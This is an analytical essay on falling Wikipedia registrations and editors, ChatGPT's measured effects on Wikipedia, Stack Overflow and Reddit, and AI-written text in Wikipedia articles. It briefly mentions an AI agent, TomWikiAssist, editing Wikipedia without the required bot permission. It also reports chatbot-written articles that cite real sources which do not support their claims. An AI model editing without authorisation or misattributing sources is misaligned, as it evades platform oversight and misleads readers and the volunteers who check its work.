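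The fall in registrations started before ChatGPT. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Account Creation Experiments* dates it from 2019, and by 2021 the projects' monthly registrations had fallen by 31,000. They fell by another 84,000 between 2021 and 2025, and ChatGPT was available for most of that time. This later fall is the best evidence of an AI effect in the registration figures, but it isn't strong evidence, because other things changed in the same years.

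A smaller audience explains only about a quarter of the fall in registrations. Yearly page views dropped by 9% over the same nine years. If registrations had dropped in proportion, there would still have been about 289,000 a month in 2025, a fall of 28,000 rather than the actual 115,000. The share explained would be even smaller if the readers who left mostly wanted a quick fact and would not have signed up anyway.

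Phones may account for much of the rest. The Foundation acknowledges on its page that the option to create an account is hard to find on a phone, that the form is outdated and performs worse than those of comparable websites, and that many well-meaning people find their internet address blocked, with little explanation of what to do. Readers have been moving to phones for years, so a bad mobile form would lose more potential editors each year even if interest in editing stayed the same.

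The results of a small redesign support this. In March 2026, the Foundation began testing a new version of the warning that people see when they start an edit on a phone without logging in. The new warning encourages them to register, whereas the old one steered them towards editing under a temporary account. Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) reports a 27% relative increase in account creation in the test. Because the warning reaches only people who have already tried to edit on a phone, it would raise total registrations by much less than 27%. Even if every route to registration improved by that much, registrations would rise to only about 257,000 a month, nearly halfway back to the 2016 level. The Foundation introduced the new warning on all its projects in June 2026, and registrations rose. But the Wikimedia Foundation's *Analyze the impact of WE1.8 account creation improvements on registration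 rates* notes that a reading challenge and other campaigns ran at the same time, so the warning may not have caused the rise.

Henner combines the two rows of the table and concludes that fewer people are doing more work. His "edits per new user" rose from 49 to 106, but the name is misleading because he divides everybody's edits by the number of new accounts. The ratio would have more than doubled even if the number of active editors had never changed, so it can't show that fewer people are doing more work.

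The growth in edits is also hard to interpret. All of it came before 2021, and edits have since been flat. A reader, Prototyperspective, commented under the essay that the total seems to include Wikidata, where people often use semi-automated tools and one change can become many small edits. Henner's count excludes bots, according to the method note, but not people who use such tools. The 37% increase in edits therefore does not show how much more volunteers are writing for the encyclopedia, or whether they are writing more at all.

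Some Wikipedians respond to such warnings by arguing that Wikipedia needs fewer people because its software against vandalism has improved. Henner accepts that the tools are better and that the articles have never been better, but he doubts that gradual improvement over two decades can explain why page views, registrations and recruitment are all falling.

### Active editors in 2025 and 2026

The Wikimedia Foundation's *DE1*, a note that defines its measures for the coming year, gives the clearest recent official figure, an average of 89,300 "retained editors" from April 2025 to March 2026. These are people who made at least one Wikipedia edit while logged in during both the previous month and the current one. A looser count in the Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 gives about 273,000 editors a month across all Wikipedias, including an allowance for people who edit without an account. Seets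 and colleagues' count of about 600,000 accounts is more than twice that, and 45% of those accounts are on the English edition. The gap between 273,000 and 600,000 may come partly from counting people once for each language they edit in.

Switching from one of these counts to another could therefore make Wikipedia appear to lose more than half its editors. The counts of retained and active editors also both include people whose edits were undone and vandals who were later blocked. Leaving out undone edits would lower the number of retained editors by about 5% but would barely change the trend. The counts exclude bots only if their accounts are declared as bots. One analyst gives the example of TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that edited Wikipedia without the proper permission and so was not among the accounts the Foundation excludes.

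The most useful figures for judging the trend are those for new active editors, the newcomers who reach five edits. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Investigate Contributor metrics growth in Wikidata (and Commons)* (2025) reports that their number fell by 20% across its projects between 2019 and 2024. The sustained decline began in 2021, when many people were probably dropping pandemic habits (registrations had jumped by 28% in the spring of 2020). ChatGPT can't have started this decline, although it may have prolonged it.

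In May 2025 the number of new active editors began to rise slightly. Most of the growth was on Wikidata and Commons, the sister site for images and other media. In July 2025, the projects had 2,113 more new active editors than a year earlier. Wikidata gained 1,204 and Commons 921, so all the other projects together, including every Wikipedia, had 12 fewer. In August the total gain was 849, but Wikidata gained 938 and Commons 334, so the others had 423 fewer.

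In June 2026, The Signpost (2026) announced that English Wikipedia had reached "a milestone in number of highly active editors", presumably a high one. If so, the number of highly active editors was growing even though recruitment of new editors was weak. Both can continue for years, as long as existing editors stay.

How long ago editors joined also varies a lot between languages. *Wikipedia Community Health Dashboards* (Denina, Aliprandi and colleagues, 2026) groups editors by the five-year period in which they made their first edit. On Italian Wikipedia, newer groups have steadily taken over from older ones, while a small core of veterans has remained. German Wikipedia has been much less successful at renewing its administrators, the volunteers who can block users and delete pages. Of 168 grants of administrator rights, 142 went to people who had joined by 2010. More recent members have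 had less time to earn the role, but fifteen years is long enough to do so. The Foundation's draft plan describes the same problem more broadly, stating that administrators and other highly trusted volunteers are not being replaced fast enough. The shortage began too long ago for AI to have had much to do with its origins.

### What happened when China blocked Wikipedia

A smaller audience could bring in fewer new editors and discourage existing ones. *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) found evidence of discouragement by studying the Chinese government's block of Chinese Wikipedia in October 2005.

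The block cut off mainland China, but people in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still read and edit. Zhang and Zhu found that these people's contributions fell by 42.8% on average after the block. A standard economic theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that people do more for a shared good when fewer others could do the work. The fall was larger among people who had taken a greater part in the site's social life, which suggests that they had been writing partly for the company and the audience.

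The block in mainland China is strong evidence that having an audience can matter to editors, because the government did not choose its date to suit editors in Taiwan. But it applies only partly to AI answers. The block removed mainland editors along with mainland readers, so the remaining editors lost people to work with and argue with. AI answers mostly take away readers who don't edit. The block was also sudden and obvious, whereas an editor would have to look up the statistics to notice a gradual decline of a few percent in readership.

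Even taken at face value, the result predicts a modest loss of contributions. Assuming that the block removed 80% of the audience and that contributions fall in proportion to readership, each 1% of readers lost would reduce contributions by a little over 0.5%, and the 8% fall in page views would reduce them by about 4%. Assuming that the block removed only half of the audience, the reduction would be nearly 7%. Much of the drop after the block may also have been a response to the loss of fellow editors rather than readers, in which case both estimates are too high.

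Henner adds that Wikipedia's content probably reaches more people than ever, through search engines and chatbots, but that editors don't feel it. If editors care about being useful, showing them this wider audience might make up for some of the lost visits. The Foundation's draft plan includes showing volunteers how often other websites link to the pages they work on. It is unknown whether that would motivate editors as much as having readers on Wikipedia itself.

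### ChatGPT's first year in twelve languages

*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) examined whether activity on Wikipedia changed after ChatGPT's release. It covers page views, visitors, edits and editors for twelve language editions from January 2021 to January 2024. ChatGPT was available in the main countries where six of these languages are spoken. The other six are spoken mostly in countries where it was banned or unavailable, although four of those countries gained access in November 2023.

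For each measure they fitted

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_1\,\text{launch}_{it} + \beta_2 d_i + \beta_3 w_i + \beta_4 t_i + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is activity in language *i* at time *t*, on a scale that works much like a logarithm but also allows zeros. The term $\alpha_i$ is the language's usual level. The next terms allow for the day of the week ($d$), the week of the year ($w$) and a straight-line trend over time ($t$), and $\epsilon$ is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient $\beta_1$ therefore measures how far activity after the launch departed from the language's own seasons and trend. The table converts the published coefficients to percentages, with an asterisk where the result was statistically significant at the 5% level:

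| Language | Page views | Edits | Editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT available** | | | |
| Arabic | +18.3%* | +23.7%* | +12.4%* |
| English | +7.5%* | +5.2% | +4.5% |
| Italian | +14.8%* | +7.4% | +6.6% |
| Swahili | −8.5%* | −9.7% | +16.8%* |
| Swedish | +10.2%* | −0.2% | +4.7% |
| Urdu | +8.5%* | −21.8%* | −6.7% |
| **ChatGPT unavailable** | | | |
| Amharic | +15.4%* | +7.5% | +1.7% |
| Farsi | +30.3%* | +3.1% | +15.2%* |
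| Russian | −5.6% | −5.4% | −0.4% |
| Tigrinya | +12.9%* | +12.9%* | +14.0%* |
| Uzbek | +20.0%* | −71.3%* | −47.1%* |
| Vietnamese | +20.7%* | −10.8% | −3.9% |

Page views rose in ten of the twelve languages, and Reeves and colleagues found no sign that ChatGPT had reduced edits or the number of editors. A simpler comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT's launch supports this finding. Edits fell significantly in four languages, but in three of them (Farsi, Russian and Vietnamese) people had no official access to ChatGPT for most or all of the year after the launch.

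The rises in page views are probably less impressive than they look. Henner's yearly totals, indexed to 100 in 2016, fell from 99 in 2021 to 94 in 2022, then rose to 98 in 2023. A straight trend line fitted to data that includes the fall after the pandemic can predict too few views for 2023, making a partial recovery look like a large gain.

Reeves and colleagues noticed that page views generally rose less where ChatGPT was available, which might mean that ChatGPT had slowed Wikipedia's growth. A simple average of the coefficients in each group gives a rise of about 8% with ChatGPT and 15% without it. But the languages within each group differ so much that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Arabic, in the group with ChatGPT, gained more than Amharic, Tigrinya or Russian, in the group without it. Results for the smallest editions are also erratic, and the Tigrinya result for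 edits matches the one for page views to the fourth decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

The study makes a sudden collapse in editing on English Wikipedia very unlikely, but it could not have detected a loss of 2% or 3%. Its published significance level implies a margin of error from about a 9% fall to a 21% rise in edits, and from about a 3% fall to a 13% rise in editors.

Reeves and colleagues suggest that editing may have held up because it is more social than reading. Editors correct, extend or remove one another's changes, so one edit tends to lead to more. Stack Overflow and Reddit, covered in the next section, offer a better test of that idea.

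### Articles that ChatGPT could imitate

An average over a whole edition could hide losses on the subjects that ChatGPT handles best. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu and colleagues looked for such losses. They took the 1,000 most-viewed English articles of each month since July 2015 and kept the 2,206 created since January 2020. They then had GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, write an encyclopedia article from each title.

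Another program turned the real article and the imitation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how closely the two lists matched. Lyu and colleagues called an article "similar" if it scored above the median and "dissimilar" otherwise, on the assumption that ChatGPT can replace Wikipedia more easily where it can write much the same article. They used a difference-in-differences estimate to compare how views and edits changed in the two groups between the year before ChatGPT's launch and the year after.

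Among articles no more than six months old, similar ones had about 29,000 fewer views a month than if they had followed the same trend as dissimilar ones. The margin of error is about 13,500 either way, so this difference is unlikely to be chance. They also had about 7 fewer edits a month, but the margin of error is slightly larger than that. When the comparison gave more weight to older articles, the gap in views remained, but the gap in edits was close to zero beyond an age of ten months.

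The gap arose because articles unlike ChatGPT's output gained views and edits after the launch. Views and edits of the articles ChatGPT could imitate hardly changed, once Lyu and colleagues had allowed for length, age and the general trend. The gap still counts as an effect of ChatGPT if the articles it could imitate would otherwise have gained just as much. The two groups moved alike before the launch, which supports that reading.

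But the groups probably cover different subjects. GPT-3.5 learned from text up to September 2021, and every article in the main comparison that was under six months old at the launch or later had been created since about the middle of 2022. The model could match such an article well only if the subject was older than the article or fairly predictable from the title, so it would do badly on surprising news. If 2023 had more surprising news, or bigger surprises, dissimilar articles would have gained readers and edits even without ChatGPT.

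Even if the effect on edits is real, Wikipedia may not have received fewer edits in total. A volunteer who stops editing an article that ChatGPT covers well may work on one that it covers badly instead, which could even be an improvement. The method would show the same gap whether the editor had moved to another article or stopped editing altogether.

The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem. Among new and popular articles, Lyu and colleagues found that readers shifted from some kinds to others, with weak evidence that editors did the same. Reeves and colleagues found no fall across whole editions. Both studies stop around the end of ChatGPT's first year, before Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States and well before the fall in page views that the Foundation reported in 2025.

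### Why a loss could take years to appear

Lyu and colleagues caution that contributors may react more slowly than readers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that Wikipedia has 100 editors, keeps 80% of them each year, and gains recruits in proportion to its number of readers. It needs 20 recruits a year to stay at 100. If readership falls by 10% and never recovers, Wikipedia gets only 18 recruits a year, which leaves it with 98 editors after the first year.

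After one year, 80 editors remain and 18 join, which makes 98. After two years there are 96.4, and after three years 95.1. The number keeps falling towards 90, where the 18 recruits exactly replace the 18 who leave. In general, the percentage lost after *n* years is

$$10 \times (1 - 0.8^n)$$

A 10% fall in readers thus eventually leads to a 10% fall in editors, but the loss is only 2% after one year and about 5% after three. A study like that of Reeves and colleagues could not detect the first-year loss.

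The result depends on the assumptions. If only 60% of editors stayed each year, almost four-fifths of the loss would come within three years. If the smaller audience also discouraged existing editors, as Zhang and Zhu's study suggests it might, the loss would be both faster and larger. For example, if the share who stay each year fell from 80% to 79%, the number of editors would eventually fall to about 86 instead of 90. If the lost readers would never have edited anyway, the number of editors would not change. After 2007, the English edition lost editors while its audience grew, which shows that the link between readers and recruits can be weak.

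With the same invented retention rate, the 8% fall in page views would reduce the number of Wikipedia editors by 1.6% in the first year. Meanwhile, the Foundation is making it easier to sign up, and wants 107,000 retained editors by July 2027, 20% more than its current baseline. If it comes anywhere near that target, the total could rise even if Wikipedia had fewer editors than it would have had without AI answers.

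## Stack Overflow after ChatGPT, and why Reddit differed

Programmers asked 109,120 questions on Stack Overflow in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, and 969 in September 2026. Editing on Wikipedia has not fallen nearly as much. Reddit, a large discussion site where programmers also ask for help, has held up much better than Stack Overflow.

### How a question becomes a public record

A programmer who gets stuck describes the problem on Stack Overflow, usually pastes in the code that fails, and adds tags such as "python" to show the subject. Other users post competing answers. Readers vote questions and answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Upvotes and accepted answers add to the writer's public reputation score. The site opened in 2008, and by January 2026 its archive contained about 60 million questions and answers.

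The archive also helps people who never ask anything. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) points out that someone with the same problem two years later could find the answer together with other users' objections, or a note that the fix stops working from version 3. A private conversation with a chatbot adds nothing to this record, and only the company that runs the chatbot can learn from the exchange. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) observes that the community can neither check such a conversation nor search for it later. Other users therefore can't correct a wrong answer, and the next programmer has to ask again even if the answer was right.

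Few people answer questions regularly. Kim and colleagues studied 926,739 people who had posted in the year before ChatGPT's release. Only 2.2% (about 20,000) had made at least ten posts, 80% or more of them answers.

### The first six months

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. The Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault mainly serve countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. Mathematics and MathOverflow cover university-level and research-level mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled poorly at the time. The study counts weekly posts, combining questions and answers, from January 2022 to May 2023.

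The difference-in-differences estimate is that Stack Overflow had 15% fewer posts in the six months after ChatGPT's release than it would have had if it had kept pace with the other sites. A steady decline began about eight weeks after the release, and the gap reached roughly 25% by the end of April 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25% as a minimum because the other sites probably lost posts too, since some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and some mathematicians surely tried ChatGPT.

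The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error allows an average loss of about 5% to 24%, and the separate estimate for questions alone, a 10% loss, is not clearly different from zero. The drop is clearer in the raw numbers. Stack Overflow's weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, they fell by about 20,000, from 60,000 to 40,000, which would have taken nearly three years at the old rate.

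Posting fell least among first-time users, by 8%. It fell by about 22% among experienced users, who had 1 to 100 earlier posts, and by about 15% among experts, who had more than 100. Experienced users and experts cut back more on answering than on asking, perhaps because an answer brings less recognition when fewer people are there to see it. The share of questions with more downvotes than upvotes after five weeks stayed flat, so ChatGPT apparently displaced good questions as well as bad ones.

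Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, studied nearly the same months with different methods. They forecast Stack Overflow's traffic from that of other popular websites, and found about a million fewer visitors a day than forecast, a loss of 12%. They also found markedly fewer questions under the 50 most popular tags than in the same months a year earlier. They found no such fall when they repeated this comparison for Reddit communities on the same subjects.

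The two studies disagree about newcomers. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts asking questions became older on average, and concluded that newer users were leaving. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues count someone who registered in 2015 but first posted in 2023 as a first-time user, even though the account is old. They put someone who joined in October 2022 and soon posted five times in a more experienced group, whose posts fell by 22%, even though that account is new.

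### From 109,000 questions a month to 969

The later figures come from a public database of the site's posts, which KIberblick queried in late October 2026:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The figures for recent months are less certain than they look. For December 2025, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 questions and PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives 3,314. The database leaves out deleted questions, which could explain why the count for July 2026 later shrank from 1,442 to 1,175, but not why the count for June grew from 1,076 to 1,705. A single month's count may be off by half, but that is small compared with a fall of 99%.

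Stack Overflow had already lost almost half of its peak volume when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates the steady decline from about June 2020 and partly blames strict moderation. Moderators closed off-topic and duplicate questions, and newcomers struggled to post anything that stayed open. Wikipedia's newcomers met a similar reception after 2007.

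This earlier decline explains only part of what followed. Between March 2014 and November 2022, the monthly total fell by an average of about 940 questions a month. If it had kept falling at that rate, the site would still have received about 66,000 questions in September 2026. Even if the decline had been twice as fast after November 2022, the site would have received about 22,000.

Another possible cause is Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated posts, which began on December 5, 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) cites research by Wang and Zheng that found fewer questions and answers after the ban. The ban followed the release so closely that timing alone can't separate their effects. A ban might well discourage people who wanted to post ChatGPT's answers, but it doesn't explain well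 why people kept asking fewer questions for almost four years. The spread of AI tools fits that pattern better. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reviews the company's yearly surveys of programmers, in which the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

The decline probably also reinforced itself, because experts had less reason to visit as questions dwindled, and their absence made the site less useful to people with questions. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study in which Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

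Kim and colleagues likewise found that regular answerers posted fewer answers in the year after ChatGPT's release. Among people who had mostly asked questions, the number who answered any fell from 7,308 in the year before the release to 3,413 in the year after. This group's average number of answers rose, but mainly because many who had answered only occasionally stopped altogether. Askers also accepted a smaller share of this group's answers. So AI may have started the collapse without being able to answer every question that has since disappeared.

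### Which questions disappeared

The loss of questions would matter little if the archive already answered them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates make up only about 3% of posts, far too few to account for the fall. But a question can add little without meeting the site's strict definition of a duplicate, so evidence on subject and difficulty is more useful.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes work by Neha Sharma and Simin Li that separated questions on familiar topics from questions that combined topics in ways new to the site. In the months after ChatGPT's launch, questions on familiar topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while those with new combinations rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. This suggests that at first the site was mostly losing its more routine questions. That can't still be true in 2026, because the site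 received only 969 questions in September 2026, fewer than the early monthly increase in questions with new combinations.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tracked the difficulty of questions about the programming language Python over three years. They drew 30 questions at random for each day and had a language model label them basic, intermediate or advanced. Advanced questions grew from 15% of the total to 54%, while basic ones shrank from 33% to 7%. The easy questions disappeared mainly from popular subjects, where AI models had the most text to learn from.

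These are shares of a rapidly shrinking total, so they don't mean that people asked more hard questions than before. The whole site had about 96% fewer questions in December 2025 than in November 2022. If Python questions fell by the same proportion, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years later | Questions left for every 100 asked before |
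|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% | 1 |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% | 3 |
| Advanced | 15% | 54% | 14 |

Hard questions declined less than easy ones, but still by more than half. The true figures for Python may be lower still, because Han and colleagues found that languages with the most questions before ChatGPT tended to lose the most.

The size of the shift in difficulty is also uncertain. Han and colleagues checked the model's labels against 124 questions on which four human raters had all agreed, presumably the easiest to classify. Their other measure, the number of decision points in the code that people post, was only 4.9% above its earlier trend after three years across 13 languages. Burtch and colleagues also found questions becoming more complex, but they measured complexity by the frequency of words with six or more letters.

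There is less evidence that the questions shifted to newer subjects. After ChatGPT's release, 3.3% of questions from regular answerers had a tag that didn't exist before the release, compared with 1.9% of questions from habitual askers. Regular answerers' questions were more often about new subjects, but this doesn't show a change over time, because no earlier question could have had such a tag.

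Some of the hard questions missing from Stack Overflow may have good answers in private chats, which are faster for the person asking. But other programmers can't find those answers there, or learn that they no longer work.

### What the company sells now

Stack Overflow the company now depends less on visits to its public site. In 2024 it made a deal to bring its content into OpenAI's models. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites a report that some users sabotaged their own posts after the deal. The company now advertises Stack Data Licensing, which offers AI developers "decades of verified, technical knowledge". It also sells advertising and Stack Internal, a service that organises a client company's knowledge for its staff and AI agents.

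Chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar insists in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* that "Stack is far from dead". The company's head of community argued similarly that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes that statement, from late October 2026. A programmer may now get a Stack Overflow answer through an AI assistant without knowing where it came from. The company has also launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents exchange and check solutions.

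The statement cites the company's 2026 survey, in which 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, while some reported asking more advanced questions and coming to verify AI answers. Just over 30,000 people took part, compared with 89,184 in 2023, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). These respondents are unlikely to be typical, because people who no longer use the site are the least likely to fill in its survey, so the true share who visit less is probably higher.

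The company is right that the old answers still exist and are still useful, but fewer than 1,000 questions a month cannot cover every new language, library and version, so the archive will go out of date. Burtch and colleagues warned in 2024 that falling contributions could also undermine long-term licensing agreements, because buyers expect new material. The company's statement does not disclose licensing revenue, so it is hard to judge how well that business is doing. Agents might eventually supply some of the missing material, but it is too early to tell how reliable it would be.

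### Why Reddit's programmers kept talking

Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to Reddit's "social fabric". Stack Overflow exists to exchange information, while Reddit's programming communities are also places to talk. A chatbot can supply a correct answer more easily than it can replace the company of other programmers. A commentator named Zaitsev gives a similar explanation in Techzine, saying that engineers come to Reddit for discussions they want to have with other people, but that a machine's reply is good enough for many technical questions.

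This fits the suggestion that Wikipedia's editing held up after ChatGPT because it is social. But Reddit and Stack Overflow differ in many other ways, including how strictly they treat beginners. Some people who gave up on Stack Overflow may have moved to Reddit, replacing users who had left Reddit for ChatGPT. The comparison also ends in March 2023, when Stack Overflow was still receiving most of its old volume.

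In a later study, *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) found that Reddit gained from Google's AI Overviews. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in ordinary search results but does not let AI Overviews cite them, so they compared 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones. Their data ran from January 2024 to July 2025, covering the periods before and after Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries on August 15, 2024.

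Relative to the adult communities, the general ones gained 12.0% in daily comments and 12.4% in commenters. Since the two rates are almost equal, the extra comments came from more people commenting rather than the same people writing more. Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in the number of new posts, which are the closer equivalent of Stack Overflow's questions.

The average general community rose from 105.4 to 114.5 comments a day, while the average adult one fell from 32.3 to 28.8. More than a quarter of the estimated gain therefore comes from the decline in the adult communities. That part is an effect of AI Overviews only if the general communities would otherwise have lost the same number of comments. Comparing percentages instead would give a larger gain, about 22%. The direction is therefore more certain than the size, though the gain is clearly above zero only if the two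 groups would otherwise have drifted apart by no more than 30% of their largest drift before August 2024.

Zhang and colleagues think that links in AI Overviews help people discover Reddit. Small and medium-sized communities gained the most in percentage terms, which makes sense if people had rarely found them before. Reddit also sells its content to Google, but the study found no similar gain in comments around the date of that deal.

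The kind of content also seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to separate communities where reading the posts is enough from those valued for discussion, advice and personal experience. The discussion communities gained 17.6 comments a day and the factual ones 7.7. This gap may partly reflect size, because a busier community gains more comments from the same percentage increase. Still, an effect of content is plausible, because an AI Overview can state a fact in full but can only partly convey what 50 people think about living in Paris.

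Even Reddit's factual communities gained comments, whereas Wikipedia lost search traffic to AI Overviews. Perhaps this is because Reddit offers readers a conversation to join, even about a factual question, while an encyclopedia article offers little beyond the facts the AI Overview has already given. The two studies also measure different things, and a count of comments would not show whether Reddit lost readers who don't comment.

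Conversation may not protect Reddit for long. Google introduced AI Mode, its search chatbot, worldwide on August 21, 2025. Zhang and colleagues extended their data to December and found that the discussion communities' advantage in comments had disappeared. Their estimates, added together, imply that the gain in these communities fell from about 17 comments a day to fewer than 5, about the same as in factual communities. The number of people commenting held up better, which suggests that some still wanted to talk to other people even after they could question the search engine.

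## AI-written text inside Wikipedia

Stack Overflow banned AI-generated posts within a week of ChatGPT's release. English Wikipedia banned AI-generated article text only in March 2026, after volunteers had spent more than two years searching for it page by page. Wikipedia competes with AI answers for readers, and AI text in its articles also takes up the time of the volunteers who check them.

AI-written text gets into Wikipedia in several ways. Some people have a chatbot write a whole new article, and others paste in a few paragraphs to expand an old one. Businesses use chatbots to write about themselves. Translators run an article from one language edition through a chatbot and post the result in another. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes how a group called OKA used low-paid contractors to translate articles with popular language models.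 The contractors had instructions in a shared spreadsheet to paste an article's introduction into Gemini or ChatGPT and look for improvements, but to change nothing until they had checked that the chatbot was right. False statements still got into articles.

### Quick to write and slow to check

Wikipedia's editors used to judge a stranger's work partly by whether it was coherent and seemed to come from someone who knew the subject. Sage Ross, a longtime editor, argued at a panel in September 2026 that this no longer works because chatbots write plausible prose about anything. Ross is chief technology officer of Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) also includes his point that people with something to sell no longer have to work hard to imitate an encyclopedia's neutral tone. Chatbots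 also pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so even an obscure article is worth manipulating.

Wiki Education has unusually good data on AI-written text in Wikipedia because it brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, from January 2026, reports that Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 178 (5.8%) of 3,078 new articles from its programmes. None of the flagged articles dated from before ChatGPT. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month checking the 178 articles against their sources.

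More than two-thirds of the flagged articles contained a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant-looking source that did not support the claim. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. Fewer than expected, only 7% (about 12 articles), had invented references.

An invented reference is fairly easy to catch because a search for it finds nothing. To catch a real reference that doesn't support its sentence, someone has to obtain the source and read it. A Taiwanese news report, 林's *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (2026), gives an example from the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. An AI-written passage cited real German and French documents, but both were off the subject, and the French one was about another species.

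If an article has 30 cited sentences and each takes ten minutes to check, an editor needs five hours to review what a chatbot wrote in under a minute. Wiki Education concluded that its staff could have researched and written the articles themselves in less time than it took to check them. A single false newspaper citation in the Haymarket article lasted nearly nineteen months because nobody with the book came forward.

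Wiki Education checked only the flagged articles, so it has no failure rate for articles that students wrote themselves. Students surely also cite sources that don't quite support them, but ordinary carelessness seems unlikely to affect nearly every sentence. The articles also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and AI models have improved a great deal since. Ross still maintained in September 2026 that chatbots usually fail to tie a particular claim to a particular source. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales took a similar view that June. He thought newer models made up less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Neither gave a new measurement. A system that reads each source before citing it might do much better than a chatbot that a student prompts once.

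### How much AI text there is

The first careful estimate was made by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They collected 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 and, for comparison, 2,965 created before March 2022, when few people were using language models to write. They ran both sets through two detectors. One was GPTZero, a commercial product whose method is secret. The other was Binoculars, which is open source and gives a text *s* the score

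$$B(s) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}(s)}{\log \text{X-PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(s)}$$

The top of the fraction uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model $M_1$ predicts the words of the text. AI-written text tends to be easy to predict, but predictability also depends on the subject. A human's article on a routine subject is easy to predict too, and an odd subject makes any text harder to predict. The bottom of the fraction corrects for this by measuring how much the predictions of $M_1$ and a second model, $M_2$, differ on the same passage. Binoculars flags a text as AI-written if its score is low, which means the text is more predictable than its subject would suggest.

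Brooks and colleagues set both detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, to flag about 1% of the old articles, and those flags are presumably all false positives. At that setting, GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles (5.36%) and Binoculars flagged 96 (3.3%). Subtracting the 1% from GPTZero's result gives an estimate of 4.36%. The published counts of flagged old articles, 39 and 31, are slightly above 1%, so 4% may be more accurate.

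The overlap between the detectors is better evidence than either result alone. Both detectors flagged 45 of the same new articles. If all their flags had been errors, and the two detectors' errors were unrelated, the overlap would have been about five. There was no overlap among the old articles.

The articles that at least one detector flagged had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles in general, and about a fifth as many links for their length. Brooks and colleagues also examined the 45 articles that both detectors flagged. Eight were promotional, including one about a British estate with supposedly notable former residents. The editor who deleted it noted that one of its links was labelled "fictional" and that the house was up for sale. Another eight pushed a political view. In one case, a user changed the result of a war in Albania from "Mixed Results" to "Victory",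 then about an hour later created an article on a related uprising. Others were harmless or even good, including some by people who write dozens of articles on snakes or fungi and seemed to use a chatbot as a writing aid, often with decent citations.

Brooks and colleagues meant their estimate as a minimum because they did not know how much AI text the detectors missed, and it may have been a lot. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve detectors, including Binoculars, on jobs that editors actually give to language models, such as continuing a half-written paragraph, summarising an article for its introduction, or making a biased sentence neutral. Earlier tests had mostly used text produced by simply asking a model for an article on some subject. On the realistic jobs, accuracy was lower by up to 10% for detectors trained on examples of the task, 20% for ready-made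 ones, and 32% for methods that need no training examples. A model that works from someone else's paragraph or sources writes more as a person would. The count of new articles is therefore weak evidence of how much AI text has been mixed into old ones.

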